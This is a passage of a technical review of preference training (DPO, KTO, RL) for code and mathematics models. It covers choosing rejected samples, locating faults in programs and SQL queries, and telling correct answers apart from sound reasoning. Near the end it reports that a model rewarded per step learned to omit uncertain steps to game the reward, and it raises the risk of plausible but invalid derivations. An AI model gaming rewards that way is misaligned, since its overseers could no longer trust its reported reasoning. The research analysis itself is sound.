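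There is a good theoretical reason to prefer the model's own failures. Let P(pass) be the probability that the model's program passes the tests for a given problem, and P(fail) the probability that it doesn't. Averaging the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own samples gives:

```
average over failing programs of ∇log π(y | x) = ∇log P(fail)
average over passing programs of ∇log π(y | x) = ∇log P(pass)
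```

All pairs start with equal weight, so if the model wrote both programs in each pair, the average first step follows the gradient of log[P(pass)/P(fail)] and raises the model's odds of solving the problem. If all the rejected programs crash, the step instead raises the odds of passing relative to crashing, and programs that run but give wrong outputs don't enter the formula. Pairs from another model don't have this property, because training on them may lower the probability of programs that the model would never have written. The argument is exact only for the first step, since the stored programs gradually stop resembling what the model writes.

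Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model, good or bad, their average gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. This leaves only the gradient from the chosen answer and a term that keeps the model near the reference, so DPO becomes almost the same as SFT. In their experiment, the two methods scored 79.7 and 79.5 on GSM8K. Running the tests and rejecting only the samples that fail gives the gradient from those samples a useful direction.

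Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the rejected answer while keeping the chosen one fixed. They used general instruction data and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. On the larger of their two datasets, GSM8K accuracy was 80.4% with the worst rejected answers and 79.0% with the best, which were the closest in quality to the chosen ones. Improving the chosen answers had a larger and more consistent effect on most benchmarks. These results are evidence against the idea that harder negatives generally improve training more, although an answer that a reward model ranks lower isn't necessarily wrong.

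In the same study, when 10% of the data was on-policy (the model's own answers), GSM8K accuracy rose from 80.8 to 82.2. With 20%, it was 81.9.

For code, more recent evidence favours the model's own failures less clearly. Cai and colleagues took their chosen programs from GPT-4o and got better results when a much smaller model wrote the rejected ones. In ExCoT, three rounds with the model's own solutions reached 67.08% on BIRD, while one round with GPT-4o's solutions followed by two with the model's own reached 68.51%. Zhai and colleagues think GPT-4o's more varied solutions prepared the model for the later rounds.

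These results may differ because the best rejected program depends on who wrote the chosen one. When GPT-4o or a developer wrote it, the model still has to learn the correct program, and a nearly identical rejected program makes that harder. This fits the results of Cai, Zhai, Erfanian and their colleagues. When the model wrote the correct program itself, it mainly has to stop making its own mistakes, so a nearly identical rejected program should do less harm. Random digits are an exception because they worked well alongside human-written solutions, but Lahlou and colleagues had first trained the model to imitate those solutions for three passes.

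## Experiments that mark where the rejected program goes wrong

The sink program has one wrong word, but DPO can also penalise the lines that correctly find the bathtub and compare the colours. Several groups have tried to confine the penalty to the part that caused the failure.

### Cutting a wrong solution at the critical step

The early argument for marking where a solution goes wrong comes from mathematics. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, point out that a wrong solution usually contains some good steps. They argue that training should contrast good and bad choices at the critical steps, where the model can't recover from a mistake.

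To find such a step, they sample eight wrong solutions per problem from the model after SFT. From each step of a solution, they let the model finish many times and estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts reaches the right answer. They cut the solution after the first step with the lowest chance and use the shortened version as the rejected answer. The chosen answer is a complete correct solution.

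In the earlier problem about change from $20, a single attempt continuing from the correct discounted price of $10.80 might succeed 30% of the time, so at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time (these probabilities are invented). After the model subtracts the undiscounted $12, those rates might be only 2% and 10%. The rejected answer would then end with that subtraction.

Setlur and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini. On GSM8K and MATH, DPO with the shortened negatives did as well as SFT with about eight times as much data. SFT on the model's own correct solutions accounted for a factor of two in data efficiency, so the negatives added roughly a factor of four. Ordinary DPO on whole solutions did not improve on SFT, even with β tuned.

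They also prove a result about an idealised version, in which both answers share every step before the one that differs. If the chosen next step is sampled according to its advantage, meaning how much it changes the chance of success, DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

In the practical version, the chosen solution need not begin with the same steps as the rejected one, so training still penalises the valid steps before the error, though not the text after it. Shortening the rejected answer may also help because long rejected answers tend to cause more likelihood displacement. Cutting solutions at random steps would show how much of the gain depends on cutting at the error.

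### Penalising only the changed lines

*Focused-DPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to code by concentrating the loss on error-prone points. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it reports a relative improvement of 42.86% on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems. An increase from 7 solved problems to 10 would give the same percentage, so the absolute gain may be small.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, locate errors through the history of a program's repair. Their method, Target-DPO, works as follows:

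1. GPT-4o writes a programming task, a program and tests.
2. If the program fails, a language model revises it using the error feedback, for up to five rounds. The share of passing programs rises from 36.7% to 67.5%, and the method discards the rest.
3. The final version becomes the chosen program, and a randomly drawn earlier version becomes the rejected one.
4. An algorithm finds the longest sequence of lines that occurs in both programs in the same order. It marks all other lines of the rejected program as changed.
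5. DPO trains on the whole chosen program but only on the changed lines of the rejected one.

Filters remove pairs that differ only in comments, formatting or variable names, along with pairs that differ too much. This leaves about 59,000 pairs. The modified loss is:

```
r⁺     = β · Σ log(π / π_ref)    over all tokens of the chosen program
r⁻     = β · Σ log(π / π_ref)    over tokens on changed lines of the rejected program
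loss   = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)
```

Target-DPO's loss counts every token of the chosen program but only the faulty lines of the rejected one, so identical tokens before the first difference no longer cancel as they do in standard DPO. The model therefore learns to imitate the whole chosen program as well as to avoid the faulty lines. SFT on the same chosen programs is an essential baseline because it shows how much of any improvement comes from imitation alone.

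The extra imitation also widens the log-ratio gap, so a pair can lose much of its weight before the model has learned anything about the faulty line.

The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B over seven scores from HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use many software libraries. The averages for the two versions of ordinary DPO were calculated from the individual scores that Wu and colleagues report.

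| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 52.1 |
| DPO | 49.3 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 49.3 |
| SFT on the chosen programs | 63.2 |
| Target-DPO | 64.4 |
| Target-DPO with an SFT term | 65.3 |

Target-DPO beats ordinary DPO by 15 points but SFT by only 1.2, so most of its gain over the starting model doesn't require rejected programs. Most of it doesn't require correct programs either. On a shorter list of benchmarks, SFT raised the starting model's average from 53.3 to 61.0 with the failing programs and to 63.0 with the correct ones. The starting model had not learned to follow instructions, so almost any reasonable examples helped.

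Surprisingly, DPO with an SFT term did much worse than SFT alone. The SFT term may have been too weak, as it would be if the code divides it by program length.

A better test of localisation is to widen the penalty while keeping the data the same. Wu and colleagues did this with the instruction-tuned model CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. Its average on six scores was 65.6 before training and 69.6 after Target-DPO. When they also penalised one or two lines on each side of the changed region, the average fell to 64.1. When half of each batch used ordinary DPO, it was 65.5. These small changes had large effects, which supports a narrow penalty, although the results seem to come from single training runs.

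When the loss covered only the changed lines of both the chosen and the rejected program, the model struggled to retain its ability to write code, apparently because it learns little from a correct line without the program around it.

Preventing common crashes appears to explain less than half of Target-DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO on BigCodeBench. With an SFT term in both cases, the share of tasks solved rose from 39.8% under ordinary DPO to 53.3% under Target-DPO, or by about 154 of the 1,140 tasks, while four common crash types fell from 369 occurrences to 308. If each failed program appears once in the error count, the decline in these crashes explains at most 61 of the additional passes. The others must come from fewer wrong outputs or fewer crashes of other types.

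Nechnech and colleagues later ran Target-DPO on models that already followed instructions and found little benefit. They used LoRA and a learning rate one-twentieth of the original, so their runs may not have trained the models enough for a fair test.

### Testing each function separately

Comparing two versions of a program shows which lines changed, but a revision can also rewrite lines that were correct. Nechnech and colleagues instead test each function separately. A larger model rewrites the reference solution as several functions and writes the tests. The model in training then receives a skeleton with the function names and descriptions, and writes the bodies. Each of its functions runs inside the reference program, so faults elsewhere in its own program can't affect that function's label.

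They train with KTO, which doesn't need pairs, and add a term for each function:

```
g_i  = Σ log(π / π_ref)      over the tokens of function i
v_i  = σ(β · (g_i − z))      if function i passes its tests
v_i  = σ(β · (z − g_i))      if function i fails
loss = (1 − v_program) + (1/n) · Σ (1 − v_i)
```

Here v_program is the same quantity for the whole program and the full tests, and n is the number of functions. z is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model, with one value for programs and another for functions. Functions without valid tests add nothing to the sum.

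The combined loss is less selective than Nechnech and colleagues suggest when they describe the method as reinforcing correct functions and penalising only the faulty one. Suppose a failing program has three functions, one of them faulty. At the start of training, the whole-program term pushes every token's log-probability down with strength β/4. The function term pushes tokens in the correct functions up by β/12 and those in the faulty function down by β/12. Overall, tokens in the correct functions are therefore still pushed down by β/6, and those in the faulty function by β/3.

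The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a program that passes the full tests despite a faulty function. Training initially makes the faulty function more likely, but only half as strongly as it does the correct functions.

These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 3B solved on the two hardest benchmarks:

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 |
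| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Target-DPO | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO on whole programs | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| KTO with function labels | 12.8 | 12.7 |

The 11.3% gain over KTO that Nechnech and colleagues report on BigCodeBench Hard is relative. The number of tasks solved rose from 17 to 19 out of 148. The gain did recur in all three training runs, with average scores of 11.3% for KTO and 12.8% with function labels. On the five easier benchmarks, the averages differed by no more than 0.2 points.

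The evidence that the labels find the right place is much stronger. In failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, the researchers replaced the failing functions with the reference versions. After this repair, 74.9% of the programs passed the full tests. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired only 1.2%. Among programs that had run but given a wrong answer, replacing the failing functions repaired 78.6%. Function tests can therefore locate many faults that produce no error message.

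Training on labels from a language model instead of test results gave worse results. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so its labels would have penalised nearly half of the functions that worked.

Function tests also revealed faults in programs that passed the full tests. One task was to find the minimum time needed to run a set of jobs with waiting periods between jobs of the same kind. The correct answer is the larger of the total number of jobs and a bound that depends on the most frequent kind. One program returned only the bound, so with ten jobs and a bound of seven it would return 7 instead of 10. The original tests included no case that exposed this fault.

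When Nechnech and colleagues ignored function labels that disagreed with the whole program's result, the scores fell to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.9% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as KTO's. This suggests that such disagreements are informative, though the difference is again only a few tasks.

### Tracing crashes and wrong results in database queries

Database queries are easier to divide because SQL has standard clauses. `FROM` and `JOIN` select and combine tables, `WHERE` filters rows, and `SELECT` picks the columns to return. *EXPO-SQL* gives each clause its own reward. It uses reinforcement learning, not DPO, but it handles crashes and wrong results separately, so we can compare how much it helps to locate each.

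A crash is easier to trace than a wrong result because the database stops at an operation it can't perform and usually names the column, table or function involved. A query that runs but returns the wrong result raises no error. Its output depends on all its clauses together, and several different edits might correct it. In general, no algorithm can identify a unique faulty clause from the results, because that would require deciding whether two arbitrary queries are equivalent.

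Even an error message shows only where the query failed, which may not be where the mistake is. In one example, the message points to a missing column in `ORDER BY`, the clause that sorts the result, but the mistake is an earlier `JOIN` with a table that has no such column. The method therefore extracts the column's name from the message, finds the clause that uses it and works back through the clauses that refer to or define it. It marks all these clauses as faulty.

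For wrong results, the method runs the query in stages:

1. It replaces the `SELECT` clause with one that returns all columns, and puts the clauses in the order in which the database logically applies them.
2. It runs the first clause alone, then adds the others one at a time.
3. It classifies the change at each stage into one of ten types, such as missing rows, extra rows or different values.
4. It classifies the difference between the query's final result and the correct one in the same way, and blames each clause whose change matches.

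Suppose a user asks for orders over $50 and the query returns only those over $100. The result is missing rows and the `WHERE` clause removed rows, so the method marks that clause as wrong. But a correct `WHERE` clause also removes rows, so if a faulty `JOIN` had lost the missing orders, the method could mark both clauses as wrong.

The training statistics suggest that the method narrows down the location of the fault, but rarely to a single clause. Early in training, it marked `FROM` as faulty in 90.1% of the queries with wrong results, `SELECT` in 72.7% and `JOIN` in 58.9%. Adding the shares for all seven clause types gives an average of about 3.3 marked types per query.

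The rewards depend on both the outcome and the blame:

| Outcome | Blamed clauses | Other clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct result | – | +1.5 |
| Wrong result | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Execution error | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B answered 71.3% of the questions in the BIRD development set correctly. Accuracy fell to 69.6% when every clause received the same reward after an execution error, to 68.9% when this was done after a wrong result instead, and to 68.5% when it was done in both cases.

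This is good evidence that locating faults helps, but weak evidence that it helps more for wrong results. The two losses differ by 0.7 points, or about 11 of 1,534 questions. They add up to 4.1 points, but removing both kinds of clause-level reward together lowered the score by only 2.8, so their benefits partly overlap.

Each step of the tracing also matters. For execution errors, using the error message alone recovered 0.5 of the 1.7 points, and working backwards recovered the rest. For wrong results, running the clauses in stages without classifying the differences recovered 1.3 of the 2.4 points. A pipeline that penalises only the clause named in the error message therefore misses most of the benefit, even though a crash may be easier to locate.

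The tracing could work with DPO, since it needs only the query, the database and the correct result. It could mark which clauses of a rejected query to penalise, as Target-DPO does with changed lines. The rewards transfer less directly, because reinforcement learning can make the correct clauses of a failed query more likely, while a masked DPO loss only stops penalising them. The gains may also differ because the model in *EXPO-SQL* writes new queries throughout training, so the feedback applies to its current mistakes.

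The order of learning may carry over too. During training, the share of queries that failed to run fell from 26.8% to 7.5%, while the share of wrong results in which the method marked `JOIN` as faulty rose from 58.9% to 67.4%. *EXPO-SQL* attributes the rise to queries that used to crash and now ran, which exposed faulty joins. A similar change from crashes to wrong results may explain why wrong results returned during training with AP2O-Coder.

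### Faults that no test exposes

Localisation improves how training assigns credit within a program, but some check must first reveal a fault. Nechnech and colleagues describe another task, in which a program had to decide whether a collection of left and right shoes could form matching pairs. It checked whether the sizes were unique instead of comparing the two sides. The only remaining test for the main function used an empty collection, so every function passed even though the program was wrong. The full tests caught the mistake, but the function labels did not show where it was.

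Target-DPO depends on its tests even more, since they decide when the repair is finished. Wu and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that the tests matched the tasks but were often simple and could miss edge cases. If a faulty line remains when the tests pass, it appears in both versions, so the method treats it as correct shared code and makes it more likely.

A similar problem arises when a model reasons in words before it writes code. If it wrongly decides in words that the question is about the sink, the line that looks up the sink follows from that mistake. Line comparisons and function tests mark only the code, so they miss the original mistake.

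Setlur and colleagues extended their method to solutions that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step. In one problem, a girl has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives another $45. The model's solution needlessly doubles $100 to $200, ignores the result and correctly concludes that she needs $5 more. The extended method also estimates the chance of success at each step of such solutions, cuts them at the first step where the chance is low, and adds the shortened versions as rejected answers. On MATH, this lowered the error rate for every amount of training data they tried.

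The extension works only if the bad step often leads to wrong answers. Setlur and colleagues warn that if the model usually recovers from such a step, the estimate will be too high and training may reinforce the step. In the bathroom example, the line that looks up the toilet would get a high estimate, because nearly every sensible completion of the program prints the correct answer.

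## Experiments that separate a correct answer from sound reasoning

In most of the pairs described so far, the chosen answer passes a check that the rejected one fails, so the model can improve by learning anything that leads to a pass. When the correct bathroom program is chosen and the toilet program is rejected, however, both programs print "no" and differ only in their reasoning. Experiments with such pairs are the most direct test of whether DPO can improve reasoning validity. Few such experiments exist, and most use mathematics instead of code.

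### How often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning

These pairs matter because many solutions with correct answers appear to contain faulty reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to mathematics problems from three models, and Qwen3-32B flagged faulty steps in 20% to 40% of those with correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used Claude as the judge, reported a share of 26% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

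Ding and colleagues also checked by hand a sample of 20 correctly answered solutions per benchmark from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They found unreliable reasoning in 4 of 20 on the 2024 AIME competition, 1 of 20 on the 2025 one, and 10 of 20 on GPQA-Diamond. Bad reasoning is far more likely to produce the right answer by chance on GPQA, which gives four options, than on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

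*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses a grading scale that separates flaws the answer depends on from flaws it doesn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 independently graded 239 correct solutions and agreed on 228. The toilet program's answer depends on its flaw, but the answer to the $100 wallet problem doesn't depend on the needless doubling, because the model didn't use the result.

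### When a code interpreter replaces the derivation

A solution can also reach the right answer with part of the argument missing. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied models that solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter, which runs Python programs the model writes. They use the term "tool-induced myopia" for a failure in which the code runs properly and the final answer may well be right, but the model uses the output in place of the argument that would justify the answer. The term doesn't cover using code for a calculation inside a full derivation.

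One of the problems asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried starting numbers up to a limit. The script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

That is true, but a finite search can't rule out larger numbers. Doing so takes an inequality. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, and the product on the other side is at most n² + 9n + 20. The first expression is larger whenever n is greater than 6, so the inequality and the script's search up to 6 together solve the problem.

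Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient, and reserved 1,000 of them for testing. In a small check, two of the researchers both agreed with 76% of GPT-5's selections, so code alone may be enough for some of the problems. They used four measures:

- Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, according to GPT-5. It can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route.
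- The win rate comes from direct comparisons. GPT-5 scores two solutions for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra, and picks the one with fewer.
- The process score comes from a process reward model, which is a model trained to score the individual steps of a solution. It can overlook a gap in the argument because it scores only the steps that are there.

They applied the last three measures only to problems with correct final answers. In the table, arrows run from the model without the interpreter to the same model with it:

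| Model | Accuracy (%) | Miss rate (%) | Comparisons won with the tool (%) | Process score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
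| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the tool raised accuracy and worsened all three measures of reasoning, but only the miss rate moved in the same direction for all seven models. The figure emphasised in the abstract, that solutions without the tool won up to 41.5% more often, comes from GPT-4.1 mini, where they won 58.6% to 41.4%. For Claude Opus 4, solutions with the tool won by just as much.

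The choice of problems may explain part of this pattern. The tool helped o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 solve many more problems, and they are also the two models whose solutions with the tool won more comparisons. Some of those comparisons may have used problems that the model solved only with the tool, so the solution without it was wrong. The newly solved problems are probably also harder, which could raise the miss rate even if the model reasoned no worse on the rest. Restricting every measure to problems that a model solved both with and without the tool would remove both distortions.

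For most models, the reasoning gap widened as the number of tool calls rose. This is consistent with the tool harming reasoning, but hard problems probably also prompt more calls. With the tool, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes and more errors of logic, assumption and strategy.

### An audit of 70 suspicious solutions

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then read 70 solutions and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). The share among all correct solutions is presumably much lower because of how they chose the 70. They considered only solutions with a correct answer where GPT-5 preferred the version without the tool and the process reward model had flagged an error. From these, they took the ten with the highest miss rates for each model.

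One of their examples shows that a model can give a correct answer without sound reasoning. A chess piece moves like a king but can't stay in the same column, and it starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board. The task is to find the greatest number of cells it can visit without repeating any. o4-mini correctly answered 43, but its attempt to prove an upper limit showed only that a path through all 49 cells needs at least 7 moves, which doesn't rule out visiting more than 43. It then asserted that a sharper count gives 43 and mentioned a computer search.

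The missing argument is that every move changes the column by one, so the path alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 cells, and an alternating path can visit at most one more odd-column cell than even-column cells, so it can visit at most 22 + 21 = 43 cells. Checking the final answer could not detect that this argument was missing.

### Training GPT-4.1 to rely less on the tool

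Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used DPO to reduce the problem in GPT-4.1. The chosen and rejected answers in each pair reach the same correct result, so correctness can't explain the preference. They built the pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 solves a training problem with the interpreter and an added instruction to treat code and its output only as hints. Correct solutions become chosen answers.
2. The researchers pick the two longest passages of text that follow a block of code in each solution.
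3. GPT-4.1 rewrites each passage twice, so that it leans on the tool's output and skips part of the derivation. The code and its output stay the same.
4. Rewritten solutions that preserve all intermediate and final results become rejected answers.

Training ran for one pass through the data with β = 0.5. About 610 problems were available. If GPT-4.1 solved a quarter of them, the same share as in testing, the chosen answers covered only about 150 problems, with at most four pairs each.

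The design is useful because the direct training signal begins at the rewritten passage, where the two answers first differ and the model starts to interpret the output of its code.

The results on the 1,000 test problems were as follows. The win rates are all against the untrained model with the tool:

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy (%) | Miss rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Process score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
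| Without the tool | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| With the tool | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| With the tool and the added instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| With the tool, after DPO | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The gain in accuracy is six problems, well within sampling error. DPO kept the benefit of the tool, whereas adding the instruction alone lost most of it. The miss rate fell by 3.3 points, to below that of the model without the tool.

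The trained model's win rate of 58.2% has a sampling error of about 3 points if the comparisons cover the roughly 270 problems that the untrained model solved. The trained model's solutions are then probably better in GPT-5's judgement, but the instruction's 52.7% could easily be chance. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say the instruction raises the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the first figure is against the model without the tool and the second is against the model with it. The proper baseline for the second figure is 50%.

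The process score fell from 85.9 to 83.3, which is the main evidence against an improvement in reasoning. The instruction alone had already lowered it to 82.9, so the trained model may have picked up this weakness from the chosen answers. Longer derivations also contain more steps that the process reward model could flag. If each step had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step solution would avoid one 90% of the time and a fifteen-step solution 86%. The score is also doubtful as a way to rank different styles of solution, because GPT-5 scored far below GPT-4.1 while solving more than twice as many problems.

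A more worrying explanation is that a model that has found an answer by search and has learned to present a derivation may write steps that look right but are invalid. The miss rate and the process score could then both fall, as happened here. Reading a random sample of the trained model's solutions would be the best way to find out.

### Better reasoning or fewer telltale phrases?

The rewriting instructions suggested stock phrases, such as "the computation suggests" and "a straightforward numerical check shows that". These are probably common in the rejected answers and rare in the chosen ones, so DPO can widen the margin by making them less likely, even if the derivation doesn't improve. The trained model might write "it follows that" instead, which GPT-5 might judge more convincing.

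The lower miss rate is some evidence that more than the phrasing changed, since a new phrase doesn't supply a missing step. But GPT-5 judges which steps are present, and it may sometimes count a bare assertion as a step. In the audit, weaker models often signalled a search with phrases of this kind, whereas GPT-5 replaced derivations with code output without saying so, which training against the phrases would not prevent.

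The trained model could also have improved by calling the interpreter less often, since GPT-4.1 without the tool had a lower miss rate and won 54.4% of comparisons. But the trained model was three points more accurate than the model without the tool, which suggests that it still used the interpreter. Counting its tool calls would show whether it did.

Two further training runs would make the result much easier to interpret. One would use SFT on the chosen answers alone, which accounted for most of the improvement in the Target-DPO experiments. The other would have GPT-4.1 rewrite the chosen passages too, while keeping the full derivation, so that both the chosen and rejected passages contained traces of editing. It would be better still to use rejected samples in which the model relied on tools without any prompting, but this would require finding such solutions first.

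Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained only GPT-4.1, citing limited resources. They used GPT-5 to select the problems, count the missing steps and judge the comparisons, so any bias in its judgements affects several parts of the study. A second judge from another developer would help. As a different precaution, *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward model trained on sound reasoning and deliberately flawed versions of it. The model receives only the reasoning, not the final answer, the code or its output, so it can't score reasoning highly just because the answer is right.

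### All four combinations of right and wrong answers

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, asked whether the chosen answer needs to be right and the rejected one wrong at all. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B and used them to train the larger Nemotron-8B with DPO. Each of four training sets had a different combination of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the average score on two tests outside the training domain, TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other subjects:

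| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score (%) | Change from the untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 | +0.61 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 | +0.44 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 | +0.07 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 | −0.02 |

The baseline in the last column, 56.65, is the unweighted average of the untrained model's scores on the two tests. Averaging the scores on the mathematics benchmarks the same way gives 71.1, which matches the baseline Lee and colleagues report.

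At face value, the results suggest that the correctness of the rejected answer matters more than that of the chosen one. Training sets with incorrect rejected answers average 0.5 points more than sets with correct ones, while making the chosen answer correct adds only 0.13 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

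But the best and worst sets differ by 0.63 points. TheoremQA has 800 questions and supplies half of the average, so ten more correct answers on it would produce a difference of that size. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled one answer from the model for each of these questions and report no repeated training runs. The order also changes on mathematics, where scores for the four sets ranged from 71.9 to 73.0. The correct-over-incorrect set was again the best, but the incorrect-over-incorrect set was the worst.

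All four sets improved the mathematics score, which is odd. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of the DPO gradient at the start of training, so if correct-over-incorrect pairs improve the model at first, the same pairs reversed should make it worse. Two correct answers drawn at random from one model don't differ consistently, so the average first step on such pairs should be close to zero.

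A gain that appears in every set therefore probably has little to do with the labels. One possible cause is checkpoint selection, because Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run. If checkpoint scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of five will average about 0.6 points above the true level.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. This may be true, but the four sets don't show it, because they weren't constructed so that the chosen responses had better reasoning than the rejected ones.

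Their other experiments did vary quality, by taking the chosen answers from increasingly strong models while always taking the rejected ones from a weak model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before. As the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers grew from about 1 point to 2, scores on science and code rose, but scores on mathematics changed little.

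They also trained on subsets of the 16,500 pairs, taking the 1,000 to 5,000 with the largest gap in one quality. Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently, and 5,000 pairs did about as well as the full set. But strong models are also right more often, so neither experiment separates coherence from correctness. The second experiment also doesn't isolate step coherence, because 87% of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for overall strategy. A cleaner test would use only pairs in which both answers are correct, train the model to prefer the more coherent one, and compare the result with training on the same pairs reversed.

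### When rejecting correct answers does harm

Di and colleagues found that including correct answers among the rejected samples lowered the mathematics average by more than six points. Lee and colleagues saw no visible damage from sets that included correct rejected answers. Rejecting correct answers may even have helped GPT-4.1. These results are compatible if the quality of the rejected reasoning matters more than the final answer.

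When Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that rejected solutions have wrong answers, they still rewarded convincing reasoning in those solutions, so DPO presumably pushed the model away from good solutions. For GPT-4.1, the rejected answers were deliberately worse than the chosen ones. In Lee and colleagues' set of pairs where both answers were correct, neither the chosen nor the rejected answers were consistently better.

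The learning rates also differed. Di and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, 200 times the 5 × 10⁻⁸ used by Lee and colleagues. At the lower rate, updates are so small that even a harmful set of pairs might have little effect on the model.

Using correct answers as rejected samples therefore requires a reliable way to find unsound reasoning, and a filter accurate enough for discarding answers may not be accurate enough for this. *Beyond Correctness* ranks correct answers with a process reward model and drops the lower half. This removes 66% of the answers with flawed reasoning, whereas dropping a random half would remove 50%. Since 26% of all the correct answers had flawed reasoning, only about 35% of the discarded half did. Discarding the other 65% loses some good data, but using them as rejected samples would train the model against sound reasoning.

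Ding and colleagues built a better detector of flawed answers by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to locate errors. Before training, the model found 98% of the flawed answers on their benchmark, but only 69% of the answers it flagged were flawed. It often flagged harmless details, such as an unsimplified fraction. After training, it found 91% of the flawed answers, and 88% of the answers it flagged were flawed. For choosing rejected samples, this gain in precision matters more than the small drop in the number found.

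They used this detector in reinforcement learning. A sound, correct answer earns a reward of 1, a flawed but correct answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. Because training compares each reward with the group's average, the treatment of flawed answers depends on the rest of the group:

| Group of eight answers | Average reward | Effect on flawed but correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | −0.25 | encouraged |
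| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.25 | discouraged |

Early in training, when the model rarely produces a sound solution, a correct answer with flawed reasoning is better than a wrong answer. In a preliminary run, Ding and colleagues penalised the two equally from the start, which slowed the early gains. With the graded reward, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 instead of 32.1, and a harsher penalty for flawed reasoning raised the score to 39.6. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 28.6 to 33.6 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, although its training problems were mathematical.

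The reasoning itself may have improved less than Qwen3-32B's verdicts suggest. Qwen3-32B found flaws in 7.1% of correct AIME 2024 answers, compared with 15.5% for the baseline, but it also labelled the detector's training data, so the model may have learned to meet that judge's particular standards. When the researchers read 60 correct answers from each model, they found unreliable reasoning in 9, compared with 15 for the baseline. This difference is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

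DPO could use the same ranking without numerical rewards. A solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning could be the rejected sample when the model has also produced a sound solution, and otherwise the chosen sample over one with a wrong answer. Nobody appears to have tested this on executed programs.

Scoring the steps also creates new ways to game the reward. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of steps before the first error, it learned to write only high-confidence steps and omit the rest. A DPO pipeline that picks chosen answers by their process scores might also favour answers with missing steps.

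### Correct actions reached through unhelpful steps

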